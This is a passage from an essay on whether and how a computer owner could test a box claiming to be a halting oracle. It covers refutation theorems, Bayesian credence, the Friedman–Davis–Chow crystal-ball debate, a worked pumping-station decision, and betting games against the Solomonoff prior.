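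| What the source gets wrong | Believe until refuted, yes/no answers | Believe only at new records, yes/no answers | Believe until refuted, with halting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tends to 1 | Rises above 1/2 infinitely often | Tends to 1 |
| Some answers of "does not halt" or "never halts" | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
| Only answers of "halts" | Tends to 1 | Stays below 1/2 from some stage on | Falls to 0 |

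This is an exception to Kosoy's claim about uncomputable functions in general. The function that gives halting times is uncomputable, yet a computer can test for it successfully.

The proof for yes/no answers fails here because Kőnig's lemma requires finitely many branches at each point, and t has infinitely many possible values. For a program that never halts, one false source could say it halts at step 10, another at step 100, another at step 1,000, and so on. The owner catches each of them, but each takes longer to catch than the one before. With yes/no answers, all these sources would give the same reply, "halts", which no run can refute.

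Kelly and Schulte use this device to argue that a computer can refute a theory even if it cannot calculate all the theory's predictions. The theory "this source states all halting times correctly" predicts every answer the source will give. No computer can derive all these predictions, but a computer can still refute the theory whenever it is false. They are arguing against the familiar view that a scientist derives a prediction from a theory, compares it with the data and rejects the theory if they differ. On that view, a computer could refute a theory only if it could calculate the theory's predictions.

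Their own example is a source that goes far beyond halting. It claims to decide every statement of arithmetic, however many alternating quantifiers the statement has, and it must support its answers with examples. If it claims that some number has a property, it has to name one, and the tester checks its answer about that number. If it claims that no number has the property, the tester goes through its answers about 0, 1, 2 and so on. A false answer to a complicated question therefore leads either to a contradiction between two answers or to a false answer to a simpler question. Repeating the process eventually produces a contradiction or a false claim about a single program, which the tester can refute by running the program. A computer can therefore reject every incorrect sequence of answers, even though no formula of arithmetic can define the correct one.

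#### What the halting times assume

In practice the owner may never reach the refutation, because some halting programs would outlast any computer.

Even true answers can be too long to write down. Suppose that the owner accepts only notations that are certain to name a number, such as decimal digits or towers of powers. A computer can then work out the largest number that an answer of L symbols can name. Halting times outgrow every computable function of a program's length, so the lengths of the true answers must do so as well. The source could keep its answers short by describing t instead, for example as "the number of steps that p takes to stop". But a cheat could give the same description for a program that never stops, so the owner still wouldn't know whether the program stops.

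Kosoy's main worry in the debate was a device that answers as if it were working in a non-standard model. If asked when a program that never halts will halt, the device would have to print a non-standard number, which no finite storage can hold. Its owner would therefore never have a complete number t to test.

The theorem about yes/no answers also applies to a source that states halting times if the source sends them one bit at a time. In another proof, Kelly and Schulte use a code that puts a marker after each binary digit of a number, 0 if more digits follow and 1 if the number is complete. This code turns the source's answers into an endless sequence of 1s and 0s. "Believe until refuted" must therefore fail for some false source. The owner can catch every mistake in a completed answer, so that source must leave an answer unfinished forever. The owner cannot rule this out by setting a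 deadline, because a true oracle would also exceed any computable limit on the number of digits.

### Why some Bayesian updates still approach 1

The theorem is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which tests on padded programs raised the owner's credence in an oracle from 0.001 to 0.999. That calculation compared the oracle only with length-limited sources, each of which fails once the programs are long enough. The theorem is about tests that must work for every source, including those to which the owner gave no credence.

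In the same calculation, giving time-limited sources a credence of 0.1 kept the credence in an oracle below about 1 per cent. In general, if a is the prior credence in an oracle and w is the total credence in false sources that would pass every test in the series, the credence in an oracle cannot rise above

a / (a + w).

For any computable series of tests that would eventually lead us to believe a real oracle, the theorem guarantees that some false sources would pass as well. Updating on the results can make our credence in the oracle approach 1 only if the prior gives those false sources a combined credence of zero.

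Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes the ideal case for a Bayesian, in which the reasoner is certain that the data come from some countable list of possible sequences and gives each one a positive credence. Updating then makes the reasoner arbitrarily confident in the true sequence, but this ignores the computation required. Belot shows that a computable Bayesian can learn to predict any class of sequences that some other computable learner can, but in general only if it never becomes highly confident in its predictions. These results concern data that a computer could have generated, so they do not directly cover a halting oracle.

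Kelly and Schulte found a sharper difficulty, which affects even sources that state halting times. The rules of probability require a Bayesian to give the oracle hypothesis a credence of 0 as soon as the answers logically contradict it. If a computable method did this and also never settled on 0 for a true source, anyone could use it to compute halting times, which is impossible. To get the answer for program x, one would search through finite lists of answers that include x until the method gave one of them a credence above 0. Any list containing a mistake would get 0, so the answer about x in the list found this way would have to be correct.

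A successful computable method must therefore be slow to detect some mistakes. If the source says "never halts" for a program that stops after a trillion steps, that answer refutes the oracle hypothesis, but a computer may have to run the trillion steps to find out. "Believe until refuted" works because it keeps its credence high until the mistake is found.

A Bayesian can work in the same way by treating the runs as observations whose results are not yet known. For example, give a credence of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the runs will never conflict with the source's answers, and 2^(−n−1) to the hypothesis that the first conflict will come at stage n. After n stages without a conflict, Bayes's rule gives the first hypothesis a credence of

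1 / (1 + 2^(−n)),

which is about 0.999 after ten stages. With complete halting times, this credence tends to the truth for every source. The price is a prior that gives positive credence to results that arithmetic rules out, which seems unavoidable for a reasoner who has not yet done the arithmetic. With yes/no answers, the same calculation only shows that no run will conflict with the source, and that can be true of a fake.

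Bayesians sometimes answer such results with convergence theorems. Kelly and Schulte acknowledge that any Bayesian who updates by the usual rule will converge to the truth with probability 1, as measured by their own prior. They leave readers to decide whether requiring success on every possible sequence is too strict or requiring success with probability 1 is too weak. The weaker standard is not very reassuring for the owner, because it allows failure on any set of sources with a prior credence of zero, and the dispute is over whether some of those sources deserve more.

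### Whether unbroken success is enough

Another participant in the online debate thought that success alone could justify belief, and imagined a machine that runs any program at an accelerating rate. Its first step takes half a second, the next a quarter of a second, and so on, so one second is enough for any number of steps. If the program stops, scientists can inspect the machine's memory; otherwise, the machine resets itself after a second. Leitsch and colleagues mention earlier ideas of this kind from the mathematician Hermann Weyl and others.

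At first, some other explanation would be more plausible than a working machine, which would contradict well-established physics. But if the cleverest scientists kept testing the machine and never found a failure, the participant argued, they should eventually revise their physics and believe that it works. It might still go wrong only where nobody can check, but so might an ordinary computer. Continuing to insist that someone will find a mistake would start to look like attributing every gap in science to God.

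Kosoy replied that the two cases differ in principle, because the owner of an ordinary computer can at least get closer and closer to certainty. This is correct, but it does not show that belief in the oracle would be unreasonable. The theorem concerns an endless series of tests, and people can run only finitely many. More sums will eventually expose any particular faulty adding machine, whereas some rival explanations of a halting oracle's answers will survive every test, so the owner's view of how far-fetched those explanations are always matters.

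As the participant pointed out, a sceptic about uncomputable machines gains little by proposing that the box works in a non-standard model, because no ordinary computer could give such a box's answers either. Kosoy had already accepted something similar. The owner can test whether the box is a theory-consistent source for PA by listing PA's theorems and checking whether any contradict the box's answers. If there is a contradiction, a computer will eventually find it, so "believe until refuted" converges to the truth about this hypothesis, even with yes/no answers. No ordinary program is a theory-consistent source, so an owner who comes to believe the hypothesis should also believe that the box does something no computer can do.

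Kosoy added that this would take extremely long, because simple computable rivals would remain plausible for an uncomputably long time. For instance, a time-limited source can set its limit by running a short program until it stops and counting the steps. No computable function of the program's length bounds that count, so a source with a very short description may keep passing tests for longer than anyone could plan to run them. The participant thought a sceptic would do better to propose a rival like this, whose mistakes are "does not halt" answers that nobody has yet refuted.

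The participant therefore has the better argument about whether the box is uncomputable, at least if the tests can go on without limit, but Kosoy has the better argument about whether it is a halting oracle. Appealing to simplicity does not help much with the second question. A source could go through all programs in order and answer "halts" whenever this is consistent with PA and its answers so far. It would be theory-consistent, so no run and no PA proof would ever expose it, but it would wrongly answer "halts" for the program that searches for a contradiction in PA. Its description would be only a little longer than that of a halting oracle, and anyone who had a true oracle could build it.

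Knowing how the box works would help more. If it is an accelerating machine that really carries out each program's steps, we would have no reason to expect its answers to be merely consistent with PA. But evidence that it works this way would have to come from physics, as Shipman argued in 1998. That physics would also have to rule out the possibility, suggested by Kosoy, that some programs halt on the machine only after a non-standard number of steps.

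## Relying on an answer that cannot be checked

An owner who never learns whether the box is a halting oracle may still have to decide whether to act on one of its answers. For that decision, only the owner's credence that the answer is correct matters.

### Davis's question about Goldbach's conjecture

Soon after Friedman published his story about the crystal ball, Davis (2004) wrote in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* that he believed he could write a machine of about 100 quadruples that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The 25-state Goldbach machine fits within that limit, although an earlier one by Adam Yedidia, announced in Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, had 4,888 states. Davis asked whether the conjecture would be proved to anyone's satisfaction if the ball answered "does not halt" for such a machine and nobody could check the answer.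 He evidently thought not, unless the aliens relented and explained how the ball works.

Friedman (2004) replied in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* that tests on the sealed ball could be enough. They would yield a "proof" less convincing than one would hope, but substantially more convincing than anything people know in science and engineering outside mathematics. He thought that learning how the ball works might not make the "proof" any more convincing.

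Hazen (2004), in *Tangential Epistemological Comment*, approved of the quotation marks around "proof" and preferred the word "evidence". He considered proof a special kind of evidence and thought other kinds can sometimes be more convincing, because authors and referees make mistakes. He compared this with a trial, where a court will admit the testimony of an eyewitness with poor eyesight but not a reliable person's report of an overheard conversation, even though the report may rightly persuade us more.

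I think this answers Davis. The ball's verdict can make the conjecture more probable, though it is not a proof, because it gives other people no steps to check. How much it raises the probability depends partly on the owner's credence beforehand, since someone already 99 per cent sure of Goldbach's conjecture has little room to become surer.

Nobody should start out certain, though, because plausible conjectures are sometimes false. *Guessing the Truth* (2010) gives two examples. Euler conjectured in 1769 that, for k greater than 2, a kth power is never the sum of fewer than k positive kth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that most numbers have an odd number of prime factors, and in 1958 Brian Haselgrove showed that this fails somewhere below about 1.845 × 10^361. A program that searches for a counterexample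 to either conjecture will therefore halt.

### Rival aliens and perverse nature

Chow did not dispute that the evidence from the ball could be convincing, but he saw nothing new in it. He pointed out that mathematicians already have this kind of evidence, for example when a number passes randomised primality tests. He then imagined a second group of extraterrestrials, who say the hyperaliens are charlatans who have monitored human mathematics, worked out which answers people can check, and stored the right ones in the ball. This second group offers an ordinary computer 10^100 times more powerful than any on Earth. Chow saw no real difference between believing one group and believing the other.

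Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, called the charge against the hyperaliens "paranoia" and wanted to refute it by choosing the questions at random. He also proposed asking the newcomers for a machine that the crystal ball gets wrong, which they should be able to supply if the ball is a fake. He hoped for tests good enough that any two balls that passed would never disagree.

Random questions would expose a source that only looks up famous answers in a table. The challenge to the newcomers is less decisive, because if the ball wrongly answers "halts" for a machine that never halts, they may be able to name the machine but not prove that it never halts. Friedman's hope for complete agreement also seems unattainable, because a true oracle and a theory-consistent source for PA can pass the same tests and still disagree.

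Chow accepted that people could catch an impostor if they asked only whether a machine halts within, say, 10^100 steps. He doubted that any finite certificate would let them check a claim that a machine never halts. Later theorems on interactive proofs show that more can be checked than he expected, but the method requires two isolated sources that share entanglement, and the hyperaliens left only one ball.

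Taranovsky answers the suspicion of fakery differently, by arguing that nature is not perverse. He compares this with our reasons for believing that the world already existed in 10,000 BC. No observation rules out that the world appeared in 9999 BC with traces of an earlier past, but nobody takes the idea seriously. It would be similarly perverse for a physical process to give right answers wherever people can check them and wrong ones everywhere else. Taranovsky adds that the full argument would depend on the physical theory and the design of the device.

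This argument works best for a device that people have built from physics they understand, because an ordinary physical process cannot track which theorems people can prove. It does not work against Chow's charlatans, who have a motive to put the errors where nobody will find them. It also does not rule out errors from ordinary limits. A machine that runs out of memory goes wrong only on large computations, which are also the hardest for people to check.

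### A decision with numbers

Suppose the owner runs a pumping station and needs a control program that never stops. A contractor supplies one, and the box outputs "does not halt". If the owner installs the program and it stops, the resulting flood will cost $50 million. If the owner rejects it, a replacement will cost $200,000, which is wasted if the original would never have stopped.

Let p be the owner's credence that the program never halts. Installing the program has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50 million, which is less than $200,000 only if p is above 0.996, or odds of more than 249 to 1.

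To calculate those odds, the owner starts with their experience. If one in five of this contractor's programs eventually stops, then before the owner asks the box, the odds are 4 to 1 that this one never will.

Now suppose the owner has tested the box on 200 of the contractor's earlier programs, chosen at random, and it got all 200 right. Engineers have established that 100 of these programs halt and 100 never do. Laplace's *rule of succession* is a simple way to turn this record into an error rate. It treats every possible error rate as equally likely beforehand, so after n correct answers and no wrong ones, the next answer has a probability of 1/(n + 2) of being wrong. Applied separately to each kind of program, the rule gives an error rate of 1/102 for both. The box therefore answers "does not halt" with probability 101/102 if the program never halts and 1/102 if it does. This answer multiplies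 the odds that the program never halts by 101, raising them to 404 to 1, so the owner should install the program.

With only 50 tests of each kind, the odds would be 204 to 1, and the owner should reject it. The mix of tests also matters. If all 200 test programs had been ones that never stop, the owner would know nothing about how the box handles programs that do stop. The rule would then give a 1/2 chance of error on those, and 200 correct answers out of 200 would raise the odds only from 4 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

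This calculation gives the oracle hypothesis no credence at all. Giving it some would only strengthen the case for installing the program.

#### What counts as a similar question

The record is useful here because the owner drew the test programs at random from the same contractor's work. Friedman imagined a similar use of random selection to test a ball that accepts machines of up to 200 quadruples. Mathematicians agree on a hard property P such that, for every 100-bit number n, a machine small enough for the ball halts if and only if P(n) is false. They choose values of n at random and offer a prize for settling each P(n). After about 100 trials, which take a century each on average, people have claimed every prize, and the ball has been right every time. Where the machine halts, they have also proved that it runs far too long for any computer to follow. Friedman concludes that the ball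 is correct, at least for statements of the form P(n) with a 100-bit n.

The restriction matters because Goldbach's conjecture is not a random draw from such a family. It also matters that people settle *every* case. If they had settled only 60 of the 100, the record would cover only questions that people can answer, and Chow's charlatans would have stored the right answers to those. Friedman acknowledged the problem of finding properties that cover more of what people want to know. The obvious choice, "machine x never halts", is presumably too easy for most small machines.

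#### What a false oracle is worth

In 2005 Finney remarked that a box which is not a true oracle, but solves every problem its owners give it, is "probably worth the money". We can calculate what such a box is worth in the pumping station example. Without the box, the owner should replace every program, at $200,000 each, because installing one unchecked would cost $10 million on average. With the box, the owner installs a program if the answer is "does not halt" and replaces it otherwise. Floods then cost an average of about $98,000 per program and replacements about $41,000, for a total of $139,000. Each answer therefore saves the owner about $61,000.

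The station doesn't need a program that runs forever, either. It needs one that runs for fifty years, which at a billion steps a second is about 1.6 × 10^18 steps. If a time-limited source has a higher limit than that, its "does not halt" guarantees everything the owner needs, even if the program would stop a century later. Chow made much the same point when he said people could still use a supposed hypercomputer up to the point where it breaks down. Most practical decisions need a guarantee only up to some limit, but Davis's needs one without a limit, because a counterexample of any size would make Goldbach's conjecture false.

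### Why "halts" and "does not halt" deserve different trust

For a question unlike any the owner has tested, the box's past error rate is a poor guide, and the owner has to consider how the box is likely to go wrong. Suppose the owner gives credence 0.9 to the box being right about the Goldbach program, whatever is inside it, and 0.1 to the question being beyond its abilities, in which case it gives a default answer. A time-limited source would default to "does not halt", while a proof-searching source might be designed to default to either answer.

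Let h be the owner's credence, before asking, that the program halts. Let r be the credence that the box is right, and d the credence that it answers "does not halt" by default. After the answer "does not halt",

P(never halts) = (1 − h)(r + d) / ((1 − h)(r + d) + h · d).

The formula for "halts" is the same, with h and 1 − h swapped and d replaced by the credence in the opposite default. The table uses h = 0.01 and splits the 0.1 between the two defaults.

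| Credence in each default | Credence that it never halts, after "does not halt" | Credence that it halts, after "halts" |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not halt" 0.09, "halts" 0.01 | 0.9991 | 0.48 |
| "Does not halt" 0.01, "halts" 0.09 | 0.9999 | 0.10 |

An answer deserves less trust if it is also the box's likelier default. The chance that "does not halt" is wrong is about 1 in 1,100 if it is the likelier default and about 1 in 9,000 if it is not. The owner's prior matters more when the answer is "halts", because even a fairly reliable box cannot easily overturn a credence of 0.99 that the program does not halt. If the owner had begun with no opinion (h = 0.5), the credence in either answer would be 0.92 if it was the likelier default and 0.99 if it was not.

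In the extreme cases, one answer is certain: "halts" from a time-limited source, and "does not halt" from a theory-consistent source for PA.

The owner can also follow up on "halts" in a way that is not possible for "does not halt". Further questions can extract the digits of the supposed counterexample. If the number is small enough, an ordinary computer can try every pair of primes and check whether any pair adds up to it. If none does, a credence of 0.10 could become near certainty within a day.

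### Three games against the Solomonoff prior

Trusting the box can be useful, so the Solomonoff prior, M, which gives a true oracle zero weight, might put its user at a disadvantage. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asked whether an AI that approximated M would still do as well as any other agent we might build, even without what we would consider correct beliefs. One commenter thought that it would learn to use the aliens' answers. A computer can follow the rule "Never expect a program to stop if the aliens answered that it runs forever", so M's mixture already contains it.

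An online discussion of the same problem compared M with a computable human player in three games. In each game, the players see the same sequence of bits, which may be uncomputable.

- *Log score*: each player states a probability for the next bit and scores the logarithm of the probability given to the bit that comes up.
- *Bounded betting*: each player starts with a sum of money and may bet any part of it on the next bit at even odds, but cannot go into debt.
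- *Forced guesses*: each player has to guess 0 or 1, winning $1 if right and losing $1 if wrong, and may go into debt.

In the log-score game, the human cannot beat M by more than a constant, because of the log-loss bound. Bounded betting is equivalent to this game. A player who gives the next bit a probability of 0.75 of being 1 can bet half their money on 1. They end the round with 1.5 times their money if the bit is 1, and 0.5 times if it is 0, so their money is multiplied by twice the probability they gave to the actual bit. After n rounds, a player who started with $1 has 2^n · v(x) dollars, where v(x) is the probability they gave to the whole sequence x. Since M(x) is at least 2^(−K(v)) · v(x), apart from a constant factor, a player who bets with M's probabilities always has at least that fraction of the human's money. If the human's method takes 20 bits to describe, the fraction is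 about a millionth, however many rounds they play.

If the players must guess every round, the human can win. Suppose each bit is the opposite of what M's player guesses, so M's player loses $1 every round. If one human always guesses 0 and another always guesses 1, each wins what the other loses, so at any moment at least one of them has lost nothing overall.

Dai had proposed a game of this kind in 2009. Yudkowsky replied that M's probabilities would get so close to 1/2 that, on a log score, M would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the bits as coin flips. When guesses are forced, however, even a tiny preference for the wrong bit loses a whole dollar. Yudkowsky also thought that such sequences would arise only in "devilish" environments. The owner of the box can't quite dismiss those, because although nobody can compute M in order to defeat it, a swindler who knows the owner's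 computable method could calculate every guess and arrange the answers to defeat that method.

#### Guessing at random

A player can defend against this by guessing at random. If the bits cannot depend on the player's coin tosses, tossing a fair coin gives an expected total of zero on any sequence. A better method, *multiplicative weights*, gives each strategy a weight, adjusts the weights after each round according to which strategies guessed right, and picks a strategy to follow with probability proportional to its weight. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* credits the user paulfchristiano with suggesting that this would do at most a constant amount worse, on average, than any human.

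No player can keep the shortfall against the best simple strategy below a fixed constant on every sequence. If the bits are fair coin tosses, every way of guessing has an expected total of zero, but after 10,000 tosses the better of "always 0" and "always 1" is about $80 ahead on average. So no player can guarantee a smaller shortfall than that on every sequence of this length. This is less than a cent a round, and with multiplicative weights the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction* describes a general result of this kind. When players choose among the advice of several experts on an arbitrary sequence, only those who randomise can prevent their shortfall from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

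Yudkowsky had asked for a more natural example, without an adversary, and Dai offered one based on the busy beaver sequence, in which ever longer runs of 1s separate single 0s. In each round, the player either accepts a sure payment of 2^(−100) or bets on 0, which pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A mathematician knows that the runs soon become far longer than 2^100 and always takes the sure payment. M's player bets on 0 whenever M's probability for 0 exceeds 2^(−100). Dai argued that the player's losses relative to the mathematician grow without limit, because M keeps assigning too high a probability to 0 at positions that are easy to describe. The losses grow extraordinarily slowly, since each mistake costs 2^(−100) and the runs are so long.

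### An agent who can ask questions

Dai thought none of the three games addressed his main question, which was whether an AI with the Solomonoff prior could make proper use of a halting oracle if the universe contained one. In all three, the players only guess what comes next and cannot interact with the world, whereas the box's owner can choose what to ask it and then act on the answer.

Dai first suggested letting the player consult an oracle before each guess. If the sequence is the digits of Chaitin's Omega, a human with an oracle can work out every digit, while M without one can do no better than chance. But Dai was not fully convinced by this example, because M might do better if the oracle were a natural part of its environment rather than something only the human could use. This seems right, since M can learn to copy replies it observes, just as it can learn to copy the digits on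 the aliens' sheet. *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is* similarly claims that M can act like a machine with an oracle, but only after seeing the uncomputable parts of its environment.

However, whether an agent sees those parts may depend on its own decisions. The bounds for the log-score and betting games compare players who receive the same observations, but an agent that can ask questions partly chooses what it observes. At the pumping station, an owner who assumed from the start that the box was guessing would consider its answers worthless, never ask it anything, and go on paying $200,000 for each program, so no observation would ever correct the mistake.
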